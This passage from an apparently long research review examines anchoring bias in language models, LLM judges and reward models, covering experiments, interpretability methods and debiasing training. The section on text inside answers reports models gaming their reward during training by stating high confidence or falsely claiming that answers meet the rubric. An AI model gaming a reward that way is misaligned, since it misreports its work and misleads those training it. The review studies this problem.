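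One model, at 0.946, anchors more than people usually do, and the other, at 0.039, anchors less. Their average is 0.49, in the middle of the usual human range, so anyone who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that the two models anchor about as much as people do.

Differences in size and reasoning could explain the gap. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and Jhang ran it with its reasoning mode switched off. Huang and colleagues had tested eleven models and found less anchoring in the larger ones and the reasoning models. Jhang also cites Takenami and colleagues (2025), who found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. But Lou and Sun, whose work first appeared in 2024, found that stronger GPT models still anchored, so general ability may not be enough to prevent anchoring.

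Jhang published the plan for the formal tests before collecting the data, which removes much of the freedom that worries Vaccaro. The tests for anchoring on random numbers found no statistically significant effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, though this doesn't prove the effect is zero. Jhang included Qwen3-8B only as a descriptive benchmark and ran no formal tests on it, but its index of 0.946 is hard to dismiss as noise.

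### What a known answer hides

GPT-6.1 Sol had no formal anchoring test because it already knew too many of the answers to the trial questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang ran at two levels of reasoning, also knew too many. This seriously limits what factual questions can show. A model that knows the height of Mount Everest can answer correctly no matter what number appears first, so its anchoring index will be zero even if it would follow a random number on any question it couldn't answer.

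If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and has an index of *a* on the rest, its average index is

(1 − *k*) × *a*

For gpt-oss-120b, an average of about 0.04 could mean slight anchoring on all 50 questions, or it could equally mean that the model repeated the anchor on two questions and ignored it on the other 48. The average alone can't show whether the model resists random numbers or just rarely has to rely on them.

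*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* gives some reason to suspect the second explanation, since the same model followed the anchor only on invented quantities.

Known answers also make the comparison between sources hard to interpret, because a model that knows the answer needs neither source. The supposedly reliable source was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that trusted it more than the random generator would be using the label sensibly but making its answer worse. Models differed in how they responded to the two labels, but these differences are weak evidence of which models judge sources well.

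Another of Jhang's experiments avoids memorised answers, although it uses labels instead of numbers.

It has 32 everyday decisions. For each, the model gives the probability that one of two options is better for the person described. Some versions of the prompt label an option as the status quo or a prefilled default, with a note that the label was assigned at random. In others, an independent adviser who has reviewed the person's circumstances recommends an option.

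The adviser's recommendation changed the probability by more than 5 percentage points in every model. The random labels often had only small effects, and none of the preregistered tests confirmed one. So these models can give more weight to an informed source than to a random assignment, even without a stored answer. It is less certain that they do the same with a random number, because a model can copy a number, unlike a label, straight into its estimate.

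According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues presented at the COLM conference in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several pathways by which a number can enter the prompt. A test that varied only the type of anchor or only the pathway couldn't show whether the other matters, and research on people suggests that both do.

### Models that may have read about the experiment

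Textbooks and websites describe the wheel of fortune experiment in detail, so it is probably in language models' training data. A model might anchor because it is reproducing the famous result, or avoid anchoring because it recognises the experiment. In either case, its answer to the classic question would be a poor guide to its behaviour on new questions.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested this by naming the anchoring effect in some prompts but not others. It also gave gpt-oss-120b an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was 0.000 in all six combinations. If the model had been acting out the textbook result, naming the effect should have raised the index. Naming the effect did change the results for conformity, another classic effect in the same paper, so the model could respond to that cue.

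*Anchors in the Machine* adds other questions and pairs of anchors to the original ones, and measures how the anchors change the probabilities of possible answers in six open models. The effects were mostly in the direction of the anchor, but their size varied substantially between models. This makes it less likely that models that show anchoring are only imitating one famous experiment.

Jev's results on a different task show that testing a model on a famous question can be misleading. Imperatrice and colleagues asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev was right all 500 times on the well-known version and wrong all 500 times on an edited one. On 30 further versions, it was wrong in 54 percent of responses. It answered eleven of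 those versions correctly every time and nine incorrectly every time.

The team did not make an edited version of the dice test. Wording mattered a lot on the other task, so a version of the dice test with a different crime might have produced a much steeper slope, or no slope.

### Matching models to people

The table compares the model tests with the human results for the most similar procedure. The last column shows whether the models were estimating something or grading an answer.

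| How the number appears | People | Models | Task for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison question, with a number from an openly random source | Often anchor, depending on the procedure | Qwen3-8B almost repeats the number; gpt-oss-120b, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 change little | Estimating facts |
| Comparison question, with the wheel of fortune's anchors and others | Anchor | Six open models mostly anchor, to very different degrees | Estimating quantities |
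| Dice sum mentioned before the question | Roughly no effect from other incidental numbers | Jev shifts by 0.05 months per point, unevenly | Estimating a sentence |
| Random score presented as a genuine earlier grade | Closest to a plausible hint, which has a robust effect | Scores fall clearly in some judges and barely in others | Grading answers |

Some models therefore react to a comparison question, which also sways people, and at least one reacts slightly to an incidental number, which doesn't sway people. But these results come from different models. A proper test of whether models follow the human pattern would give the same model the same questions, once with a comparison question and once with an incidental number. Vaccaro collected data of this kind, but without separate results for each method, they don't show whether models follow the pattern.

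No row covers numbers flashed too quickly to read, because a language model has no real equivalent. A person can look at a photograph of a football player and pay no attention to the number on the shirt, but a language model processes every token in its prompt, including the digits of a ticket ID, although it may give them almost no weight. Incidental numbers may therefore still affect models, even though they failed to move people in replications.

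The tests also don't cover the experiment in which students considered their social security digits as a price. The negotiation study that Jhang cites also involves prices, but an opening offer is not an irrelevant number, because it gives the other side information.

The only grading experiment in the table is by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Its largest standardised shifts were −0.71 for Llama 3.2 3B and −0.67 for GPT-4.1. These shifts don't show that judges are far more suggestible than people, for whom the effect of incidental numbers was *d* = 0.04. The experiment used a grade that seemed relevant, whereas nobody had a reason to use the incidental numbers.

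Two of the estimation tests come fairly close to the format of grading. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, had models answer on an eleven-point percentage scale, with and without a comparison question first. Jev's dice test used a question type that TypeSafe describes as a way to rate content against ordered levels, so a developer could also use it to grade an essay. Neither test shows how an irrelevant number would affect an essay's grade.

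It is unclear whether a random number would influence grading more or less than other tasks. A capable model can often ignore an anchor because it remembers the fact in question, but it can't remember the right grade for an essay it has never seen. However, a judge has the essay and the rubric, whereas a model estimating an invented quantity has only the anchor. Grading probably falls between recalling a fact and estimating an invented quantity, because the judge has some evidence but no certain answer. People anchor under those conditions, which the experiments on gpt-oss-120b don't test.

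## How a number in the prompt changes the output

Some models follow a random number closely and others ignore it. Researchers have examined the models' probabilities and internal calculations to find out why. Most of this work uses estimation questions, and the studies that look inside judges did not test random numbers.

### Confident models shift less, even when they are wrong

A model that can answer a question from its own knowledge should rely little on an anchor. Owusu and Feldman tested whether this protection comes from knowledge or only from confidence. They gave 50 slot machine questions to six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and a distilled model from each family, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

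For each question, they measured three things:

- **Certainty:** the highest probability the model gave to any of nine candidate answers when the prompt had no anchor.
- **Error:** the distance between the model's average answer and the truth, as a share of the true value.
- **Shift:** the total variation distance between the probabilities with and without the anchor, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. A shift of 0.1 means that a tenth of the probability moved to different answers.

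An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a shift smaller by 0.037 (*p* = 0.001). Error had no significant effect once the analysis included certainty (*p* = 0.48). The anchor therefore shifted high-certainty answers by about the same amount whether they were right or wrong.

Part of this could be arithmetic. A model's probabilities come from raw values called logits, and adding 1 to an answer's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. That would raise the probability of the anchor's value from 10 to 23 percent, but only from 2 to 5 percent if the model strongly prefers another answer. A small shift in probability therefore doesn't prove that the number had little effect inside the model, though certainty is still useful for predicting which answers will change.

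Owusu and Feldman also conclude that post-training strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. When they pooled the models, a one-standard-deviation rise in certainty reduced the shift by only 0.012 in base models (not significant), but by about 0.084 in instruction-tuned models and 0.066 in distilled ones. Among individual models, however, the reduction grew with instruction tuning in Qwen (from 0.023 to 0.084) but barely changed in Llama (from 0.055 to 0.053). Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models' confidence scales don't match, which would hide the link when the data are pooled. If so, the pooled comparison exaggerates the effect of post-training.

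High anchors produced larger shifts than low ones, and the difference was significant in four of the six models. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, low anchors evidently changed the probabilities without consistently pulling answers down. The average answer moved towards the low anchor on 50 percent of questions, which is what chance would give, and towards the high anchor on 86 percent.

### Familiar facts and invented quantities

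In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of 0 on familiar facts and about 1 on invented quantities, which looks like an extreme version of the confidence effect. The medians don't reflect the 3 to 4 percent of invented items on which the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

The paper gives equal weight to two readings of an index near 1, that the model was severely biased or that it was making rational use of the only number available. The formula for combining two scores shows how the second could be true. If the error variance of a model's own guess is 100 times that of the number's source, the number should get a weight of 100/101, or about 0.99. Similarly, someone with no idea how much of an imaginary commodity a country produces should stay close to the figure in the question if whoever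 wrote it might know something.

That condition doesn't hold for a slot machine. A model should give its number no weight, however unsure the model is, so the rational reading can't explain the shifts that Owusu and Feldman measured. Nor can it explain why Qwen3-8B nearly repeated numbers that its prompt attributed to a random-number generator. It remains a good explanation for gpt-oss-120B, but the experiment covered only the two extremes of knowledge. Testing the explanation would require questions on which the model has partial knowledge, because a model that combined evidence sensibly would rely gradually less on a plausible number as its own knowledge improved.

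### Restoring one activation at a time

A language model processes its prompt in layers. At each layer, it represents every token by a list of numbers called an activation. Attention modules bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward modules then process each token separately. To find out which activations matter for an answer, researchers can copy them from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching. Huang and colleagues used three runs:

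1. **Clean run:** the model processes the whole prompt, including the anchor, and the researchers save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** they add random noise to the input for important tokens, such as the anchor and the subject of the question, which changes the probabilities of the answers.
3. **Restored run:** they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

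If restoring a single activation brings the probabilities much closer to those of the clean run, that activation carried information the model needed. The team measured the gap between two sets of probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which is zero when they are identical:

recovery = *D*(clean, corrupted) − *D*(clean, restored)

One experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ten questions that had already shown anchoring. Six used a comparison question and four used an irrelevant number. Restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" helped only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. The model's own answer to the comparison question hardly mattered. Irrelevant numbers had some effect, but less than the subject of the question did.

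Huang and colleagues describe anchoring as shallow for this reason, but the term can mislead. Attention copies information forward through the prompt, so by the middle layers the number's influence may already have reached the last token, where the model produces its answer. Restoring the number's own token at that point would do nothing, even if the influence were just as strong. The experiment therefore shows the layer at which the number's token stops mattering, but its effect on the answer could continue through later layers. Noise also removes everything the token contributes, so recovery measures the token's overall importance to the answer rather than its pull towards the anchor specifically.

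### The same pathways for low and high anchors

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation, which is slow for a model with many thousands of connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Researchers run the model on two prompts and record how much each activation differs between them. They then multiply each difference by the activation's gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in that activation would alter the output. A connection scores highly if the anchor changes it and the output is sensitive to that change.

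Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, applied this to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine lettered answers. Each prompt with a slot machine number had a control in which a string of Xs, equally long in tokens, replaced the number. This is a better comparison than leaving out the whole sentence, because the rest of the slot machine sentence stays the same. The output they tracked was

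*m* = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor's value)

A fall in *m* means the anchor's value has gained on the correct answer, even if the correct answer still scores higher. On average, *m* fell in every model, and it fell further with high anchors than with low ones. The average fall ranged from 0.12 for the base Llama model with low anchors to 7.10 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model with high ones. The larger effect of high anchors partly depends on the measure, however, because low anchors moved the average answer further in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

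To check their ranking of connections, the team kept the highest-ranked ones at their values from the control prompt and replaced all the others with values from the anchored prompt:

recovery = (*m*(kept) − *m*(anchored)) / (*m*(control) − *m*(anchored))

A recovery of 1 means that the kept connections account for the whole effect on *m*. Averaged over sets of different sizes, recovery was 0.92 to 0.97 when the team ranked connections and 0.60 to 0.71 when it ranked whole components by the equivalent method. The effect therefore seems to pass through particular connections, and there seems to be no single "anchoring component" that a developer could remove.

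In the Llama models, the important connections appeared in the early layers and dropped off sharply after the middle layers. In the Qwen models, they were mostly in the middle and later layers. Huang and colleagues found their shallow pattern in a Llama model, so it may not apply to models in general.

Within a model, low and high anchors affected the output through much the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5 percent of connections were the same for both, and a set chosen with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. The overlap between base and instruction-tuned versions was only slightly smaller, but their sets were less interchangeable. With low anchors, the base Qwen model had a recovery of 0.917 using its own top 5 percent and 0.291 using the instruction-tuned model's. A developer who found a way to block these connections would have to test it again after any further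 training.

Blocking these connections could also do harm, because they might carry a price or measurement that the answer depends on. Owusu and colleagues found that random connections did much worse than their sets, but that doesn't establish that their sets carry only irrelevant numbers.

The number of possible answers also affects the results, which makes them harder to apply to judges. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the low anchor lowered the average answer and the high anchor raised it. If each direction were a coin flip, this would be 25 percent.

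| Model | Two options | Five options | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 87 | 76 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 38 | 42 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 27 | 80 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 40 | 66 |

Owusu and colleagues used nine options in their main experiment because smaller sets gave unstable results. But judges often choose among five scores or between pass and fail, and the instruction-tuned models showed the pattern less often with so few options.

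### How much of an answer to attribute to the number

*Anchors in the Machine* measures the number's contribution without looking inside the model. It divides the prompt into four fields: an opening scene such as a spinning wheel, a comparison question, a final question and the anchor. Including or omitting each field gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the prompt. The anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure originally devised for voting power, is the average change in an answer's log probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight combinations *S* of the other fields:

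β = (1/8) Σ [log *P*(answer | *S* with anchor) − log *P*(answer | *S*)]

The paper calculates β for every answer from 0 to 100 percent, takes the average, and compares the averages for high and low anchors.

A model's estimates can shift a lot without a large difference in this average. GPT-Neo 125M's estimates rose with the high anchor by 4 to 11 percentage points on all ten main prompts, but the attributed contribution fell on eight of them. Gemma 2B's estimate rose by 28.7 points on one prompt, where the contribution rose sharply, and by 35.7 points on another, where it didn't change.

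This happens because an estimate depends on which answers gain probability, while the average β weights all answers equally. Suppose a model gives equal probability to 20 and 60, so its average estimate is 40. If a high anchor adds 1 to the log probability of 60 and subtracts 1 from that of 20, the average contribution is zero. But after rescaling, the probability of 60 is 0.88 and the estimate is about 55. An anchor that raised every answer's log probability equally would have a large β and leave the estimate unchanged.

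Banzhaf values also average over incomplete prompts, including some with the number but no question, so a number can have a small Banzhaf value and still change a judge's grades. A developer who wants to know whether it does should measure the grades directly.

### Inside a judge

A judge has to assess an answer and then express the assessment in the requested format. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for these two stages in five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar.

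The team used a form of attribution patching to trace the connections that produce ratings and those that produce categorical verdicts, such as yes or no, on the same items. The two share a component in the middle and later layers, which the team calls the Latent Evaluator. Format-specific components, called Task Formatters, turn the assessment into a digit or a word. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference between a high and a low rating.

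They then saved the Latent Evaluator's activations from a prompt that led to a 5-star rating and inserted them while the same model processed a prompt that would normally lead to a negative verdict. In Qwen2.5 7B, this flipped at least 99 percent of verdicts on three of the five tasks. In Qwen2.5 14B, it flipped only 4 to 5 percent on two of those tasks and 41 percent on the third. Feldhus and colleagues mostly blame the formatters for the failures, but they acknowledge that the inserted pattern might be specific to ratings. The evidence for a clean division into two stages is strongest in one fairly small model.

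Two other papers concern how a judge reaches its grade. *Beyond Scores* (2026) traced how two specially trained judges rate summaries, and found that information flows through them in an organised way rather than jumping directly from surface features to a rating. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examines whether a preference inside a judge carries through to its output, and cites earlier work in which simple classifiers predicted preferences from a judge's activations more accurately than its written verdicts did.

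The division Feldhus and colleagues make suggests two ways a stray number could affect a grade, though they did not test anchors. The number could change the assessment, or it could only make a particular digit more likely. In the second case, it should shift a 1–5 score but not a yes-or-no verdict on the same answer. GPT-4.1 also followed wrong compliance labels, so an earlier evaluation can clearly do more than favour a digit, but a random number may not.

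Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, come closer to testing how irrelevant information affects a judge. They added cues to answers without changing the answers' factual content, and had seven judges grade the answers from 1 to 10. Some of the cues were notes that 92 percent of reviewers had found the answer helpful, or that 87 percent had found it unhelpful.

The unfavourable note lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 1.56 points on average, the largest effect of any cue. The favourable note lowered them too, by about 0.46. Both numbers are high, so a simple pull towards the number would have raised the scores in both cases. The words around the number, or the mere presence of a review, must have mattered more. (Reviewers' opinions are also some evidence of quality, so using them isn't necessarily a mistake.)

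The team compared activations at the prompt's last token with and without each cue, in cases where the cue had clearly changed the score. Adding the typical difference to the activations for an ordinary prompt lowered the score, as the cue had done. Subtracting it from the activations for a prompt with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

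For the reviewer notes, the team made this change at layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues found that the anchor's own tokens mattered only in the first half of the same model. The two results are compatible if attention moves a cue's influence to the last token in the early layers and that influence stays there until the model writes its answer.

### Whether grading is a low-confidence task

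Nobody can look up the correct grade for a new essay, so language model judges may be unsure of their scores and therefore easy to anchor. The best support comes from Temkit's experiments on judgments in long chats, where earlier judgments shifted the model's answers about twice as much on items where its answers already varied. Human graders also often disagree, which suggests that several scores can be reasonable for the same answer.

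A judge can still be confident when there is no single correct grade. In the digit test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured one score, yet a low prior score made it favour another. Unlike a number from a slot machine, the prior score looked like real evidence, so the example doesn't refute the confidence result, but it does show that a confident judge can be easy to sway when the number seems relevant.

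Judges also differ from estimating models in which direction they shift more. High anchors had a larger effect than low ones in most of the estimation results, whereas the judges in *Inside the Unfair Judge* reacted mainly to unfavourable cues. These cues lowered their average scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points, while the kinds of favourable cue that raised scores at all did so by only 0.02 to 0.24. If judges behaved like models making uncertain estimates, we would expect high numbers to skew their scores more than low ones.

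The estimation studies don't test whether irrelevant numbers skew grades, because none of them has a model grade an answer. Their multiple-choice questions also always include the anchor's value among the options. In a grading prompt, a prior score of 3 would be one of the possible answers, but a six-digit ticket ID would not. Owusu and Feldman's method could easily be adapted to grading. A researcher would record the probability of each score without the added number, then add a slot machine result that is also a possible score and check whether the least certain grades shift most.

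## Reward models and training

No published experiment seems to have measured how an irrelevant number in a reward model's prompt changes its scores. The closest evidence comes from studies of numbers inside the answers and of small changes to the wording.

### One number or a written verdict

Most reward models are language models whose final layer outputs a single number, *r*, instead of scoring every possible next token. Developers train them on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using people's choices between them. The probability that answer A is preferred to answer B is

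P(A over B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the answers people chose. Only the difference between the rewards counts, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, and a reward of 3 means little by itself.

A generative reward model generates its verdict as text. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested three that take both answers in one prompt and indicate the preferred one through the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B".

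A model that writes a grade from 1 to 5 can copy a 3 from its prompt, but a reward model that outputs only *r* can't, because it doesn't write digits and the 3 isn't on *r*'s scale. This rules out anchoring by copying, but the 3 could still change *r* because it passes through the same layers as the rest of the prompt.

### Random confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They appended a line such as "Confidence: 8" to answers from RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They chose the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The models they tested included ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a language model trained directly on preferences, whose probabilities can serve as rewards.

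When two copies of the same answer differed only in their stated confidence scores, both models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores.

These numbers carried no information, but they seemed relevant because the prompt asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and a writer's confidence is often a reasonable clue to whether an answer is right. All the identical copies had a number, so the comparison can't show whether high numbers raised the reward or low ones reduced it. It does show that a reward model can respond to the size of a random number, at least when the number is part of the answer and is presented as a rating of it.

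In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five reward models. They used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers because some of the models favoured particular ratings on a numerical scale.

They also tested hints in the user's message, which are closer to an anchor in the prompt. They took questions that a reward model ranked correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then agreed with the user on 24 to 63 percent of these questions. One of the four datasets was a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, so some of the suggested answers were presumably numbers. But a suggested answer is a plausible hint, like an earlier grade, and an irrelevant number such as a ticket ID could have a far smaller effect.

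*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used JudgeBiasBench to test for twelve types of bias in seven models that output a score and eleven that write a verdict. It found substantial biases in both kinds of model. One of the twelve types uses a cue stating that 90 percent of people believe one answer is better. Here too the number comes with a claim about the answer, so a change in the verdict wouldn't show that the 90 itself had any effect.

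### Small changes to the input

Wu and colleagues tested whether reward models keep their preferences when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and random web addresses. None of the transformations they describe adds an irrelevant number. Accuracy fell substantially for both the seven models that output a score and the three generative models.

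Changing the format of answers to maths problems caused one large drop in accuracy. In the original data, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent. The model had apparently used the format to tell which answer was right.

Some transformations barely changed the rankings but greatly changed the rewards, which Wu and colleagues warn could make training unstable. An irrelevant number could have the same effect, so it would be useful to know when a shift in rewards that preserves the ranking would still harm training.

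### When a shift would matter

What follows is a derivation from an assumed formula, not a measurement. Suppose an anchor *a* pulls every score towards itself with weight *w*:

shown score = (1 − *w*) × true score + *w* × *a*

With *w* = 0.2 and an anchor of 1, four answers would change as follows:

| True score | Shown score | Passes a threshold of 4? | Distance from the group average, before and after |
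|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | No, as before | −1.5 and −1.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | No, as before | −0.5 and −0.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | No, but it did before | +0.5 and +0.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | Yes, as before | +1.5 and +1.2 |

The ranking stays the same, but only one answer passes instead of two. With an anchor of 1, an answer would need a true score of (4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 4.75 to pass, compared with 3.75 for an anchor of 5.

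Comparisons between answers are safer. The difference between two shown scores is

(1 − *w*) × (difference in true scores) + *w* × (difference in anchors)

If both answers have the same anchor, the second term is zero, so the anchor's value has no effect on the preference. The pull still shrinks the gap between the answers by a fifth. If the scores are treated as rewards, this lowers the preference for an answer scored 5 over one scored 3 from 88 to 83 percent. A flat shift, such as taking 0.4 off every score, would not change the preference.

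The same applies to training methods that generate several answers to one prompt and subtract the group's average score from each. The subtraction removes the anchor's value and leaves only the shrinkage (last column of the table). Some of these methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), also divide by the group's standard deviation, which removes the shrinkage too. A ticket ID in the prompt is the same for every answer in the group, so under this formula it would do little harm to training.

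Anchors don't cancel out when they differ between the answers being compared. Suppose the anchor makes up 20 percent of the score. If the prompt shows an anchor of 1 with an answer worth 4 and an anchor of 5 with an answer worth 3, both answers score 3.4, and a 73 percent preference for the better one falls to 50 percent. At this weight, a ranking reverses only if the gap between the anchors is more than four times the gap in quality. Anchors on a 1-to-5 scale differ by at most 4, so only answers less than a point apart could swap places. Prior scores could cause this problem if each answer were shown with its own.

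Rounding can also break the cancellation. A judge that writes only whole numbers would turn the four shown scores into 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the answers worth 3 and 4 would tie even though they had the same anchor.

The pull may not be linear. In tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1's response to prior scores fitted the formula fairly well on a summary but looked more like a flat shift on a piece of creative writing. Nobody has measured *w* for a reward model, and an anchor from 1 to 5 isn't in the same units as *r*, so the formula applies more naturally to judges whose grades serve as rewards.

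### Text inside the answers

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested the effect of phrases about identity rather than numbers. They trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on people's preferences between replies to legal questions on Reddit. It chose the preferred reply about 79 percent of the time. Putting any one of five phrases before both replies changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Putting "I am a woman" before only the worse reply cut accuracy by 18 percentage points, and putting it before only the better one raised accuracy by 9.

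The derivation predicts this pattern, but the test is imperfect. The model reads both replies in one prompt, so its preference isn't simply the difference between two separate scores.

Text inside an answer is especially risky in training because the model being trained controls it. If the reward model prefers "Confidence: 9" to "Confidence: 2", the model being trained can get a higher reward by writing 9 every time. Leng and colleagues found that models stated high confidence more often after being trained on preferences than before.

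*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar problem that doesn't involve numbers. During training, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the task required, and the judge could give these answers high scores. The mean score was 0.83, and it fell when a judge regraded the answers with instructions not to reward such claims alone. The original judge also often gave full marks to every answer to a prompt. Subtracting the group average from each score then leaves zero for every answer, so the model can't learn from the scores which answer was better.

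### Training on altered inputs

An obvious way to teach a model to ignore a number is to train it to respond the same way with and without the number, which is called consistency training. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced a version that collects a model's own answers to ordinary prompts, then trains the model to give those answers when the prompt also contains a misleading cue. The training cues were suggested answers, but the tests also covered other cues, including an irrelevant fact about one of the options.

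*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) added a version of consistency training that matches the model's internal activations instead of its output. Both versions reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's tendency to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs by about the same amount.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of consistency training on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used cues that pointed to lettered answers, not numerical anchors. All four made the models follow the trained cue less, but the benefit was weaker for five kinds of cue that hadn't appeared in training. It also depended on where the cue was. Training always put the cue before the question. For cues of similar initial strength, matching activations in Llama removed 82 percent of the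 errors when the cue came before the answer options and only 17 percent when it came after them. A judge trained to ignore a number at the top of its prompt might therefore still be swayed by one at the bottom.

Training also reduced the influence of correct cues at least as much as that of wrong ones. That wouldn't matter for a slot machine's number, which is never worth following, but it could matter for an earlier grade from a reliable evaluator. Fein and colleagues had the same difficulty with a method that removes one direction from a reward model's activations without retraining it. They couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

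Consistency training doesn't seem to remove the mechanism behind the errors. Gupta and colleagues reset a small set of attention heads, known to carry cues to the answer, to the values they take without the cue. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors, about the same share as before the training.

For reward models, Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring an answer *y* and its paraphrase *y′* differently. If *s* is the human score, training minimises

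(*r*(*y*) − *s*)² + α × (*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))²

where α sets the strength of the penalty, usually 10. The table gives the percentage of pairs that an ordinary reward model and one trained with the penalty ranked correctly.

| Type of question | Original inputs: ordinary | Original inputs: with penalty | Altered inputs: ordinary | Altered inputs: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
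| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty improved accuracy on altered inputs in three of the four categories but lowered it somewhat on the original inputs. Training on paraphrases also helped with very different formats that the model had not seen in training. It may not help with irrelevant numbers, though. A good paraphrase leaves the numbers in an answer unchanged, so the model gets little practice at ignoring changes in them.

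Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each training example with random identity phrases before the answers. This greatly reduced the effect of those phrases. Training on phrases about race also reduced the effect of phrases about gender, and vice versa, though by less. Replacing the phrases with random numbers would be simple, but they didn't test that.

### Training on misleading numbers

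Huang and colleagues tested fine-tuning on numerical anchors, including unrelated numbers, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Before any remedy, an irrelevant number clearly affected the answers to 29 percent of questions for Llama and 35 percent for Qwen. They conclude that none of the remedies they tried eliminates anchoring. However, they asked the models for estimates rather than grades.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* describes the only one of these remedies that trains a reward model on random numbers. Leng and colleagues made two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They trained the model to prefer the high score on good answers and the low score on bad ones. After training, the model preferred low scores on bad answers, and its ranking of answers without scores hardly changed.

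Correcting the reward model improved the models trained on its rewards. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, a Llama 3 8B model answering directly had a calibration error of 0.22 after training with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the corrected one, using the same prompts. Its accuracy was about 77 percent in both cases.

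But the corrected reward model had learned to use the number, and a reward model should learn to ignore a truly irrelevant one. The checks on the reward model used the same "Confidence:" line as the training, so they don't show whether the correction works in another format. The team's other method removes the confidence score before the reward model scores the answer, then adjusts the reward according to whether the confidence was justified. It reduced the calibration error to 0.05 on the same test.

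*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model making forecasts relies too heavily on the most recent figures. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on statistically optimal forecasts corrected this on examples the model hadn't seen. This differs from anchoring on an irrelevant number because the recent figures are relevant to the forecast. Still, the result suggests that training can change how much weight a model gives to a number, at least within one kind of task.

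### Searching for answers that fool the model

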